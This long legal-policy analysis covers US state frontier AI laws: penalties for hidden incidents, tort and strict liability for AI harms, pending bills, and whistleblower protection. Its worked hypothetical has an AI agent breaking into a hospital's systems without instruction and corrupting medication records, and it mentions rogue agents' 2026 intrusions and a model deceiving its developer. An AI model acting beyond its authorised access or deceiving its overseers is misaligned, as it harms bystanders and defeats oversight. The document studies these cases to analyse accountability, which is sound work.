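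The state laws now set the same maximum penalty for a report that arrives a day late and for a first violation in which a company hides an incident for a year. Legislators could keep the $1 million limit for late or incomplete reports and set a much higher one, perhaps a share of revenue, for companies that knowingly hide an incident. The objections to high caps mostly concern doubtful cases and honest errors, so they are weak objections to a higher cap for deliberate concealment.

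Daily penalties distinguish between those two cases, but they can also discourage late reporting. A company that finds an overlooked incident after 200 days would face up to $200 million in penalties under the FRONTIER Act if it reported the incident, so it might stay silent and hope no one finds out. A reduced penalty for companies that report their own failures would give it a reason to come forward, but neither the bill nor the state laws include one.

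## Liability for harm and the absence of strict liability

Civil penalties paid by developers go to the state, and in Illinois they go into one of the Attorney General's funds. A person injured by a model gets none of this money and must sue for damages to cover losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. The three state frontier AI laws give victims no new right to sue, so victims depend on tort law, the general rules on when one person must compensate another for harm.

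### One injury under three rules

Suppose a logistics company uses an AI agent built on a frontier model. While looking for delivery data, the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, which nobody told it to do, and corrupts the medication records. A patient receives the wrong dose, and the injury costs her $2 million in lost earnings and medical bills. She has no contract with the developer or the logistics company.

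Under negligence law, she must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. She has a good case if the developer released the model after its own tests had shown the model attacking outside systems. If the developer ran every test that experts recommended and the behaviour never appeared, she will probably lose and bear the $2 million loss herself.

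Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the conduct of its maker. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective, for example because it lacked a practical safeguard against breaking into other people's systems that would have prevented the attack. A maker is in principle liable for a defect even if it took every care, but many American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

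The plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product rather than a service or a form of speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes recent cases that support her argument, including *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

Strict liability in its fullest form applies to activities that remain highly dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting with explosives. If a court put frontier AI in this category, the patient would have to prove only that the developer's activity caused her injury and that the injury resulted from the danger that makes the activity exceptional. The developer would owe her $2 million however careful it had been. No American court appears to have treated AI development this way.

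### What the state laws leave to existing law

SB 53 does not make a developer liable for harm its model causes, nor does it penalize the developer for that harm. A developer whose model contributed to a hundred deaths would not violate the act if it had published accurate documents, followed its framework and reported the deaths on time. The same is true in New York, and in Illinois if the developer also obtained its yearly audit.

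SB 53 comes closest to a standard of care in its findings, where the California Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. Nobody can enforce a finding, but a victim's lawyer could cite it to argue that reasonable care requires more precautions for a more dangerous model. New York's legislature adopted almost the same sentence.

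All three laws also have a savings clause, a provision that keeps other law in place. Under section 5(c) of SB 53, the act's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies" that people already have. Section 1424 of New York's act and section 30 of the Illinois act are nearly identical. The patient can therefore still sue for negligence, and because none of these laws contains a safe harbour, the developer can't defeat her claim merely by showing that it complied with the frontier AI law.

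They also contain no private right of action for victims. Section 1427(2) in the New York State Senate text and section 25(d) in the Illinois General Assembly text expressly rule one out. California's law has no such provision, but only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, and California courts rarely let individuals sue under a statute unless the legislature clearly intended it.

Section 1427(3) of New York's RAISE Act also provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. California and Illinois have no equivalent. The clause probably changes little, because defendants in tort cases can already blame others. "Factor" is broad, and a developer might argue that it covers its model's own unexpected behaviour. However, the clause affects only how courts read the RAISE Act. If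 New York adopted a separate law barring that defence, as California has, the clause would not override it.

### Would a missed report help a victim in court?

Violating a safety statute can itself prove negligence, under a doctrine called negligence per se. California courts presume that the violator was negligent unless it shows otherwise. New York courts generally treat breach of a specific duty in a state statute as negligence, while Illinois courts treat a violation as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut. In each state, the statute must be intended to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred, and the violation must have caused that harm.

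Most of these claims would fail on causation. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident become reportable only after some harm has occurred, so a missing report can't have caused the first injury. Later victims have a better argument. Suppose thieves use a stolen model to disable one hospital's systems on 4 January, injuring a patient, and the developer never reports the incident. If the thieves attack a second hospital on 20 January, patients there would have to prove that a report would have led officials to warn the hospital in time. State officials have no duty to issue warnings and no power under these laws to shut a model down, so the developer would argue that a report would have changed nothing.

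The developer could also object that such a claim amounts to a private right of action, which New York and Illinois refused to create. The victim could reasonably answer that a negligence claim exists without the frontier AI law, which only helps define reasonable care, and that the savings clauses preserve existing remedies. Some judges would still hesitate to find a developer negligent solely because it broke a statute that victims can't enforce.

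A developer's violation of its own frontier AI framework would usually help a victim's case more than a missed report. If the developer had promised to test each model for attacks on outside systems and then skipped the test, the link to the patient's injury would be direct. Courts usually treat a company's own rules as weak evidence, and New York courts disregard internal rules that demand more than reasonable care. But these laws require large developers to follow their frameworks, so the patient could argue that the framework is no longer just an internal rule, which gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

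### Could a victim obtain the report?

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, even documents exempt from public-records requests. Neither California's Public Records Act nor the frontier AI laws limit litigants' discovery rights. The patient would ask the developer for its copy of the incident report. If the report contained trade secrets or described unpatched flaws, the court would probably limit who could read it rather than withhold it.

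The state's copy of the report would be harder to get. California officials can resist disclosing information they received in confidence if the public interest in keeping it secret outweighs the need to disclose it in the case. The company's legal advice about the report would usually remain privileged, but the report itself would not, because the company had sent it to the government.

Even a short report could matter, because it gives the developer's reasons for thinking the incident qualified. At trial, the company would find it difficult to retract a statement that it had lost control of a model and that someone was hurt as a result.

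Congress took the opposite approach for cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, neither a company's mandatory reports nor drafts written solely to prepare them are subject to discovery or admissible as evidence. Federal law also bars accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board from damages suits. A similar rule in the state AI laws would let developers write more frankly. Victims would lose little, because they could still demand the logs and test results behind the reports, which are usually better evidence.

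### Laws and bills that deal with harm directly

Other legislatures have tried to settle who pays when AI causes harm, though few of their proposals have become law.

| Measure | Rule on harm | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products, including software | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in fault-based claims | Withdrawn in 2025 |
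| AB 316 (California) | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Duty to take reasonable care against critical harms | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI LEAD Act (US federal) | Negligence and product liability, with private suits | Bill in a Senate committee |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (US federal) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
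| CLAIM Act (US federal) | Easier suits by third parties | Draft released in October 2026 |
| H 8052 (Rhode Island) | Right to sue developers for injuries caused by AI | Introduced February 2026, not enacted |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Safe harbour for catastrophic harm | Introduced February 2026, not enacted |

#### The European Union

The most important of these measures, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. EU member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to products that companies put on the market before then, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

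If the patient lived in the EU and the developer released its model in 2027, she would have to prove a defect, her injury and the causal link between them. The court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the developer refused. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and she had shown that the defect or link was likely.

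A developer can defend itself by arguing that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. This could be a strong argument when a model behaves in a way that nobody had seen before. Free and open-source software is outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property used exclusively for work. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July 2026 intrusion, because it is a company and because the prototype behind most of the attack had never been on the market.

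The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a developer had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected no agreement on the proposal and would withdraw it, which it did later that year. Businesses, and people with losses that the product directive doesn't cover, must therefore rely on the separate laws of the 27 member states.

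#### California's two approaches

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing or enabling mass casualties or very costly damage. Only state officials could have enforced this duty. Supporters replied to critics that negligence law already required such care. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 kept the idea only in its finding about due care.

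AB 316, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is narrower. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim and preserves other defences, including that the defendant didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. In the hospital case, the developer could still argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour, which a jury might find hard to distinguish from the barred argument that the agent acted autonomously.

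#### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals sue AI developers in federal court over a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for the last of these, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

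The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was not part of its design. Contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability would be unenforceable. But the strict liability rule applies to a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", so it would be difficult to apply to a model that escaped during internal testing.

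If a product broke an applicable safety law, courts would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. This would probably not help someone whose only complaint was that a company filed an incident report late or not at all, because that is a failure by the company rather than a flaw in the model.

The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) criticised the bill's findings, which attribute teenagers' deaths to chatbots, because no court had yet established liability in such a case. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk records that Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

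The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 prompted more specific proposals. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so a developer whose agent broke into a hospital unprompted could argue that nobody intended the intrusion. On 1 October, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make both developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, in criminal as well as civil cases.

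Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft CLAIM Act the following week. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help someone like the patient, who never agreed to use the model. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a different idea, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A regulator would check those steps in advance, rather than a court judging them after an injury.

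The White House has taken two positions on liability. Its March 2026 policy framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). By October, the administration preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). These positions are compatible if developers are liable for what their agents do unprompted but not for crimes that users commit with them. But Stanciuc also reported that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. If it doesn't, relying on lawsuits would leave many victims without compensation.

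#### Rhode Island and strict liability for bystanders

Rhode Island legislators have come closest to a state law that would make AI developers liable regardless of how much care they took. Companion bills in the General Assembly in 2025 would have made developers liable for harm to people who were not using the AI system, except where a user's intentional or negligent behaviour caused the harm.

Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a developer could also defend itself by showing that the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The standard applies to the model's conduct, not the developer's, much as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if it trained the employee well. The defence would fail in the hospital case, because a human who broke into the hospital's computers would not have met that standard.

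The exception for users' behaviour is a serious limit. If a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer would not face this form of liability because the harm would result from intentional misuse, even though frontier AI laws are meant to prevent this kind of disaster.

The 2025 bills did not become law. Four representatives introduced the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) in February, and the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists it only as introduced.

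#### The safe harbour in Illinois SB 3444

Illinois considered the opposite policy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused through certain weapons or a model's autonomous conduct. The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

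This would have removed liability for ordinary negligence only in the worst disasters, such as those with 100 or more deaths. Victims of smaller disasters could still have sued a developer whose carelessness contributed to the harm. The developer also had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so if it later ignored its own plans for monitoring the model, it would have kept the protection unless its conduct was reckless.

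OpenAI supported the bill, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the bill's effect, since it would have protected careless developers but left reckless ones liable. In spring 2026 the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) showed the bill in a Senate committee with a deadline of 24 April and no recorded vote. The legislature instead passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, whose savings clause preserves negligence claims.

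### The attorneys general against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 without waiting for new liability laws, after Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping with suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

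These cases rely on laws other than the frontier AI acts, which would be of little use in them. The alleged injuries happened to separate people on separate occasions, so together they would not amount to a catastrophic risk, and a conversation that harms one user is not normally a critical safety incident. For now, older laws on misleading claims, negligence and defective products cover the harms people most often report.

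### The argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most detailed case for strict liability, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He objects to negligence mainly because courts ask whether a developer skipped a reasonable precaution, but rarely whether it should have released the model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a developer can take every known precaution and still impose a large risk on others.

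Suppose a release would earn $50 million in profit and, even with every known precaution, would cause $80 million in expected harm to outsiders. A developer that takes those precautions owes nothing under negligence, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $80 million, so it would wait until the model is safer.

Victims also have trouble proving carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives this as a reason for its model bill, which would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Unlike the state laws, the bill would count harms over any 12-month period together. Victims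 could sue, and developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to their customers.

The institute's bill would impose strict liability for incidents that kill 100 or more people, the same number at which SB 3444 would have removed liability for negligence. Because the threshold is so high, the hospital patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers would be strictly liable only for disasters whose damages they might be unable to pay.

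#### Harms too large to pay for

Bankruptcy limits how much a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million. Strict liability alone would therefore make the developer account for only a tenth of the risk.

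Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals a weakness that could have caused a catastrophe. In this example, liability falls $900 million short of the expected harm. If the same weakness would on average cause nine smaller accidents, an extra $100 million in each case would make up the difference.

American law makes this difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation are constitutional. For the hospital patient, an extra $100 million would be 50 times her loss. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The method makes economic sense, but it would probably need legislation, and courts might still find it unconstitutional.

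Compulsory insurance is another option. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would inspect developers, set conditions and charge more for riskier models. A 1957 law requires American nuclear operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool for larger accidents, and it caps their total liability. Insurers know much less about AI, and in 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Incident reports would help insurers estimate the risk, but the state laws keep those reports confidential.

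### Replies to the argument

#### Causation

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation. In the hospital case, the victim could use logs to show which agent entered the computers. It would be much harder to show that a model's advice was decisive for someone who built a weapon using textbooks, websites and several chatbots. The victim would need the conversation records and expert testimony on what the attacker could have done without the model. Strict liability would therefore work best when an agent acts on its own and leaves records.

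#### Misuse by third parties

Opponents object to holding developers liable for other people's crimes. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrongdoing, except when it was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it. The White House took a similar view in its March framework and, The Fulcrum reported, also urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

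This is a good objection when a model gives ordinary help that the criminal could easily find elsewhere. It is weaker when a developer sells expert-level weapons help that few people could otherwise get, because the developer controls the safeguards and a terrorist can rarely compensate anyone. A legislature could limit liability to cases in which the model materially increased what the wrongdoer could do. The state laws already draw a similar distinction by excluding information publicly accessible elsewhere from their definition of catastrophic risk.

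When several companies are involved, victims may also struggle to work out whom to sue. The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. A companion model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes the same approach. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model.

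#### Open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor users, correct a flaw in every copy or withdraw the model. It may also earn nothing from the people who download it, leaving no revenue from them to pay for insurance. Strict liability might therefore end open releases of the most capable models. Researchers and small companies use these releases, which also let outsiders examine how a model works.

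Supporters of strict liability reply that an irreversible release deserves more caution. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would hold developers responsible for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after they publish a model's weights. The time limit makes the risk easier to insure. But to decide whether a harm was foreseeable, a court would still have to judge what the developer should have known, which removes much of the simplicity of strict liability.

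#### Innovation

Developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model helps a laboratory find a new drug, most of the gain goes to patients. A company that must pay for all the harm but keeps only part of the benefit may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Strict liability could also favour the largest companies, which can best afford insurance, and developers in countries that don't impose it.

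One answer is that governments can reward useful research directly without leaving accident victims to pay for it. Another is that liability costs little if the risks are as small as developers say. Neither fully addresses the concern about foreign competition, though courts can sometimes hear claims against foreign companies that sell to local customers.

Strict liability would also change what a developer has reason to hide. Under negligence, an internal test that revealed a danger is often the victim's best evidence, so a company may prefer not to run it. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so running the test doesn't add to its liability and may help it prevent an accident. But the company would have more to gain by concealing that its model was involved, because that would be most of what a victim had to prove. An incident report would therefore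 be more useful to victims and expose the company that filed it to greater liability.

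## Protection for employees who report risks

A developer that wants to hide an incident needs its own staff to stay silent, because officials can seldom detect one from outside. The incidents that became public in 2026 mostly left traces on other organisations' computers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) lists rogue agents' activity on an Australian Medicare site and US government websites as well as on the German wiki. A model that deceives its developer inside the company's own network leaves no such trace. The engineer who reads the model's logs may be the only person able to tell the state, and she could lose her job and her unvested shares for doing so.

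Unlike the California and Illinois laws, New York's RAISE Act has no rule against retaliation, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

### Whom California protects, and for what

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which protect a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify how much of the employee's job this work must be. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that a court could limit the definition to the safety staff who work on catastrophic risk or extend it to anyone with some responsibility for information security.

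Section 1107 supports the wider reading because it has its own definition of a critical safety incident. Developers have to report a theft of model weights only if it kills or injures someone, but section 1107 also counts a theft that causes only "damage to, or loss of, property". A security engineer who guards the weights is therefore addressing the risk of a critical safety incident even if a theft would never hurt anyone. Section 1107.2 repeats SB 53's exclusion of falls in share price.

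This broader definition affects who is covered, not what they may report. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

An employee who reports a theft that caused only financial loss does not automatically meet either test. She might qualify if the company had ignored the security measures promised in its frontier AI framework, which would be a violation.

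The first test is hard to meet. LawAI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. Few engineers can estimate casualties that precisely. Under the "reasonable cause" standard, an employee can be wrong about the danger and still be protected, but she needs grounds for thinking the harm could be large enough to meet the definition.

#### Whom they may tell

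Section 1107.1 lists who can receive these reports: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

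Section 1107.1's list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, so an evaluator who used the office's portal to warn of a danger that broke no law would have no protection under that section. If she reported a violation, California's older whistleblower law would protect her, because the office is a government agency.

LawAI also criticises the lack of a confidentiality requirement for reports to the state, although section 1102.7 of California's Labor Code does require officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The protection is weaker afterwards, because the Attorney General may pass covered employees' reports to the governor, legislators, the federal government and state agencies. The Attorney General must first consider certain risks, but these do not include revealing the employee's identity.

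#### Contracts and internal reports

A developer may not make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents these disclosures. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 departure from OpenAI shows why such bans matter. His refusal to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Section 1107.1 would stop a developer from using such an agreement to keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but would not stop it from using one to keep her from talking to a newspaper.

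Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or in writing at least once a year.

Large frontier developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a reported risk. This requirement doesn't apply to any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

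A covered employee can use the channel if she acts in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause". LawAI notes that someone could use the channel as intended, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under section 1107.1 when the company dismisses her. Her anonymity may not last long. If only six people worked on an evaluation, only those six could have written a detailed complaint about it, and the law doesn't expressly forbid the company to work out which one did.

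### If the company retaliates

Suppose an evaluator tells the Attorney General on 1 March that her employer skipped a test its framework required, and the company dismisses her on 20 March in a round of layoffs. To win, she must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It need not be the only reason.

The burden then moves to the company, which must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is higher than a preponderance of the evidence but lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A layoff list from February naming her would help the company a great deal, but a manager's recollection that her work had been slipping probably wouldn't be enough.

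This rule matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and under an ordinary burden of proof that uncertainty favours the employer. SB 53 might not have covered her concerns, though, because it doesn't count harm to individual children as a catastrophic risk.

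The evaluator can also ask a court for an injunction, for example to reinstate her while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

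Section 1107.1 does not mention back pay or other damages. LawAI assumes that a successful employee could recover damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts litigation over what relief is available. The older whistleblower law is in a chapter that expressly preserves claims for damages, and the new provisions are in a separate chapter that does not. The uncertainty mainly affects employees who reported a danger that broke no law, because they can sue only under the new provisions. Employees who reported a violation can sue under both laws.

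SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation. According to LawAI, the state can impose at most $10,000 per violation under the general whistleblower law. For a large developer, a lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent.

### Is the definition too narrow?

An earlier version of SB 53 protected "an employee", according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Legislators later narrowed this to covered employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objected that the final wording excludes thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members.

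Employees outside SB 53's own whistleblower protections are still covered by section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. It protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a violation of a state or federal law or regulation. They may tell a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and they may testify to a public body conducting an inquiry. The same shifting burden of proof applies. A receptionist who learns that her company has concealed a critical safety incident is therefore legally protected if she reports it.

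*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, goes further, arguing that the additional provisions have serious side-effects when California already had significant protections. One plausible side-effect is that a developer may hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has filed a weak complaint. But this risk already existed under section 1102.5, and SB 53 extends it only to a limited group.

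Section 1102.5 resolves the critics' objection only where someone has broken the law. Before SB 53, few rules applied to catastrophic AI risk, so employees had few violations to report. Now a false safety statement, a failure to follow a safety framework or a failure to report an incident counts as a violation they can report. San Francisco Public Press overlooked this when it wrote that protection depends on an injury that has already happened or a predicted catastrophe. Still, many dangerous situations are lawful, partly because the list of reportable incidents is short. In those situations, whether a worker has any protection in California depends on the definition of a covered employee.

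The state could fix part of this without new legislation. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are inadequate as written but that the state's interpretation could make them adequate. If the Attorney General announced that "covered employee" includes security engineers and product staff who handle safety problems, developers would have a reason to treat them as covered. A court would not have to agree, though, and a cautious employee would want to know whether she was covered before she spoke.

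### Illinois and New York

Section 20 of the Illinois act repeats most of California's wording, including the ban on restrictive contracts, the notices and the internal channel. It makes one clear improvement by adding the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It leaves out California's provisions on attorney's fees, shifting the burden of proof and injunctions. The act sets no fine for retaliation and creates no private right of action, so an employee could not sue under it alone.

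She would instead use the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which the new law preserves. Since January 2025, that act has protected employees who disclose what they believe in good faith to be a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of casualties and applies in every industry. For most purposes, it protects AI staff better than the new chapter the legislature wrote for them.

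New York's general law, Section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader still. It protects current and former employees, and individual independent contractors, who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to a single person can be enough. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay and attorney's fees, and award punitive damages for wilful or malicious retaliation.

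New York, unlike California, usually requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer and give it a chance to correct the problem before they go to a public body. Exceptions include imminent danger and cases where the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. The lack of a whistleblower chapter in the RAISE Act is therefore less serious than it first appears. New York staff do lack the anonymous internal channel with its regular reports to directors, though most large developers will have to run one for their Californian staff.

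### The European Union

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection has applied since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and subcontractors' workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's actions, which LawAI considers important in places where both members of a couple often work in AI. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions. In California, she would first have to prove that the report contributed to the detriment.

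The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, not of dangers that break no rule. This gap is smaller than it would be in California because the AI Act requires providers of the largest models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who believes her company is neglecting a serious danger can therefore usually describe it as a breach. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and it is doubtful how far these laws would protect someone who works in San Francisco for an American company.

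### The bills in Congress

No federal statute protects private-sector employees specifically for reporting AI risks. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company that pays them. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might allow someone to steal advanced AI technology, even if no theft occurred.

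Protected reports would include those made to regulators, law enforcement, supervisors and any member of Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. The burden of proof would shift to the employer much as it does in California. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

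Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal available. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. The original bill already covers contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the proposal by adding them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add injunctions and protection for public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent.

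The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower provision. Rep. Trahan's office summarises all nine of its sections, and none deals with retaliation. The same sponsors' earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls the omission odd because the new bill would let any member of the public report an incident to the Commerce Department. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not stop her employer from dismissing her for it.

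The bill would not displace Section 1102.5, because it preserves generally applicable state laws. Since the section covers violations of federal law, any employee in California could report a breach of the new federal duties. SB 53's whistleblower chapter is more vulnerable to displacement, since it applies only to frontier developers. Workers in states without strong general whistleblower laws would have little protection.

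### An evaluator, a sales engineer and a contractor

Imagine three people at the same developer. One evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, another demonstrates products to business customers, and the third is a self-employed specialist whom the company pays to attack its models and find weaknesses. Each learns of two problems and reports them to the state or federal attorney general or, in the EU, the AI Office:

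- The developer has concealed a theft of weights that led to an injury, and the thief still has the model. This breaks the reporting rules.
- A new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The developer has followed its framework and said nothing false, so it has broken no law.

The table shows whether each would have protection if the person worked in that jurisdiction.

| Law and problem | Safety evaluator | Sales engineer | Contractor |
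|---|---|---|---|
| California, concealed theft | Yes | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Only if legally an employee |
| California, lawful danger | Yes | Probably not | Only if legally an employee |
| Illinois, either problem | Yes | Yes, under the Whistleblower Act | Only if legally an employee |
| New York, either problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU, concealed theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
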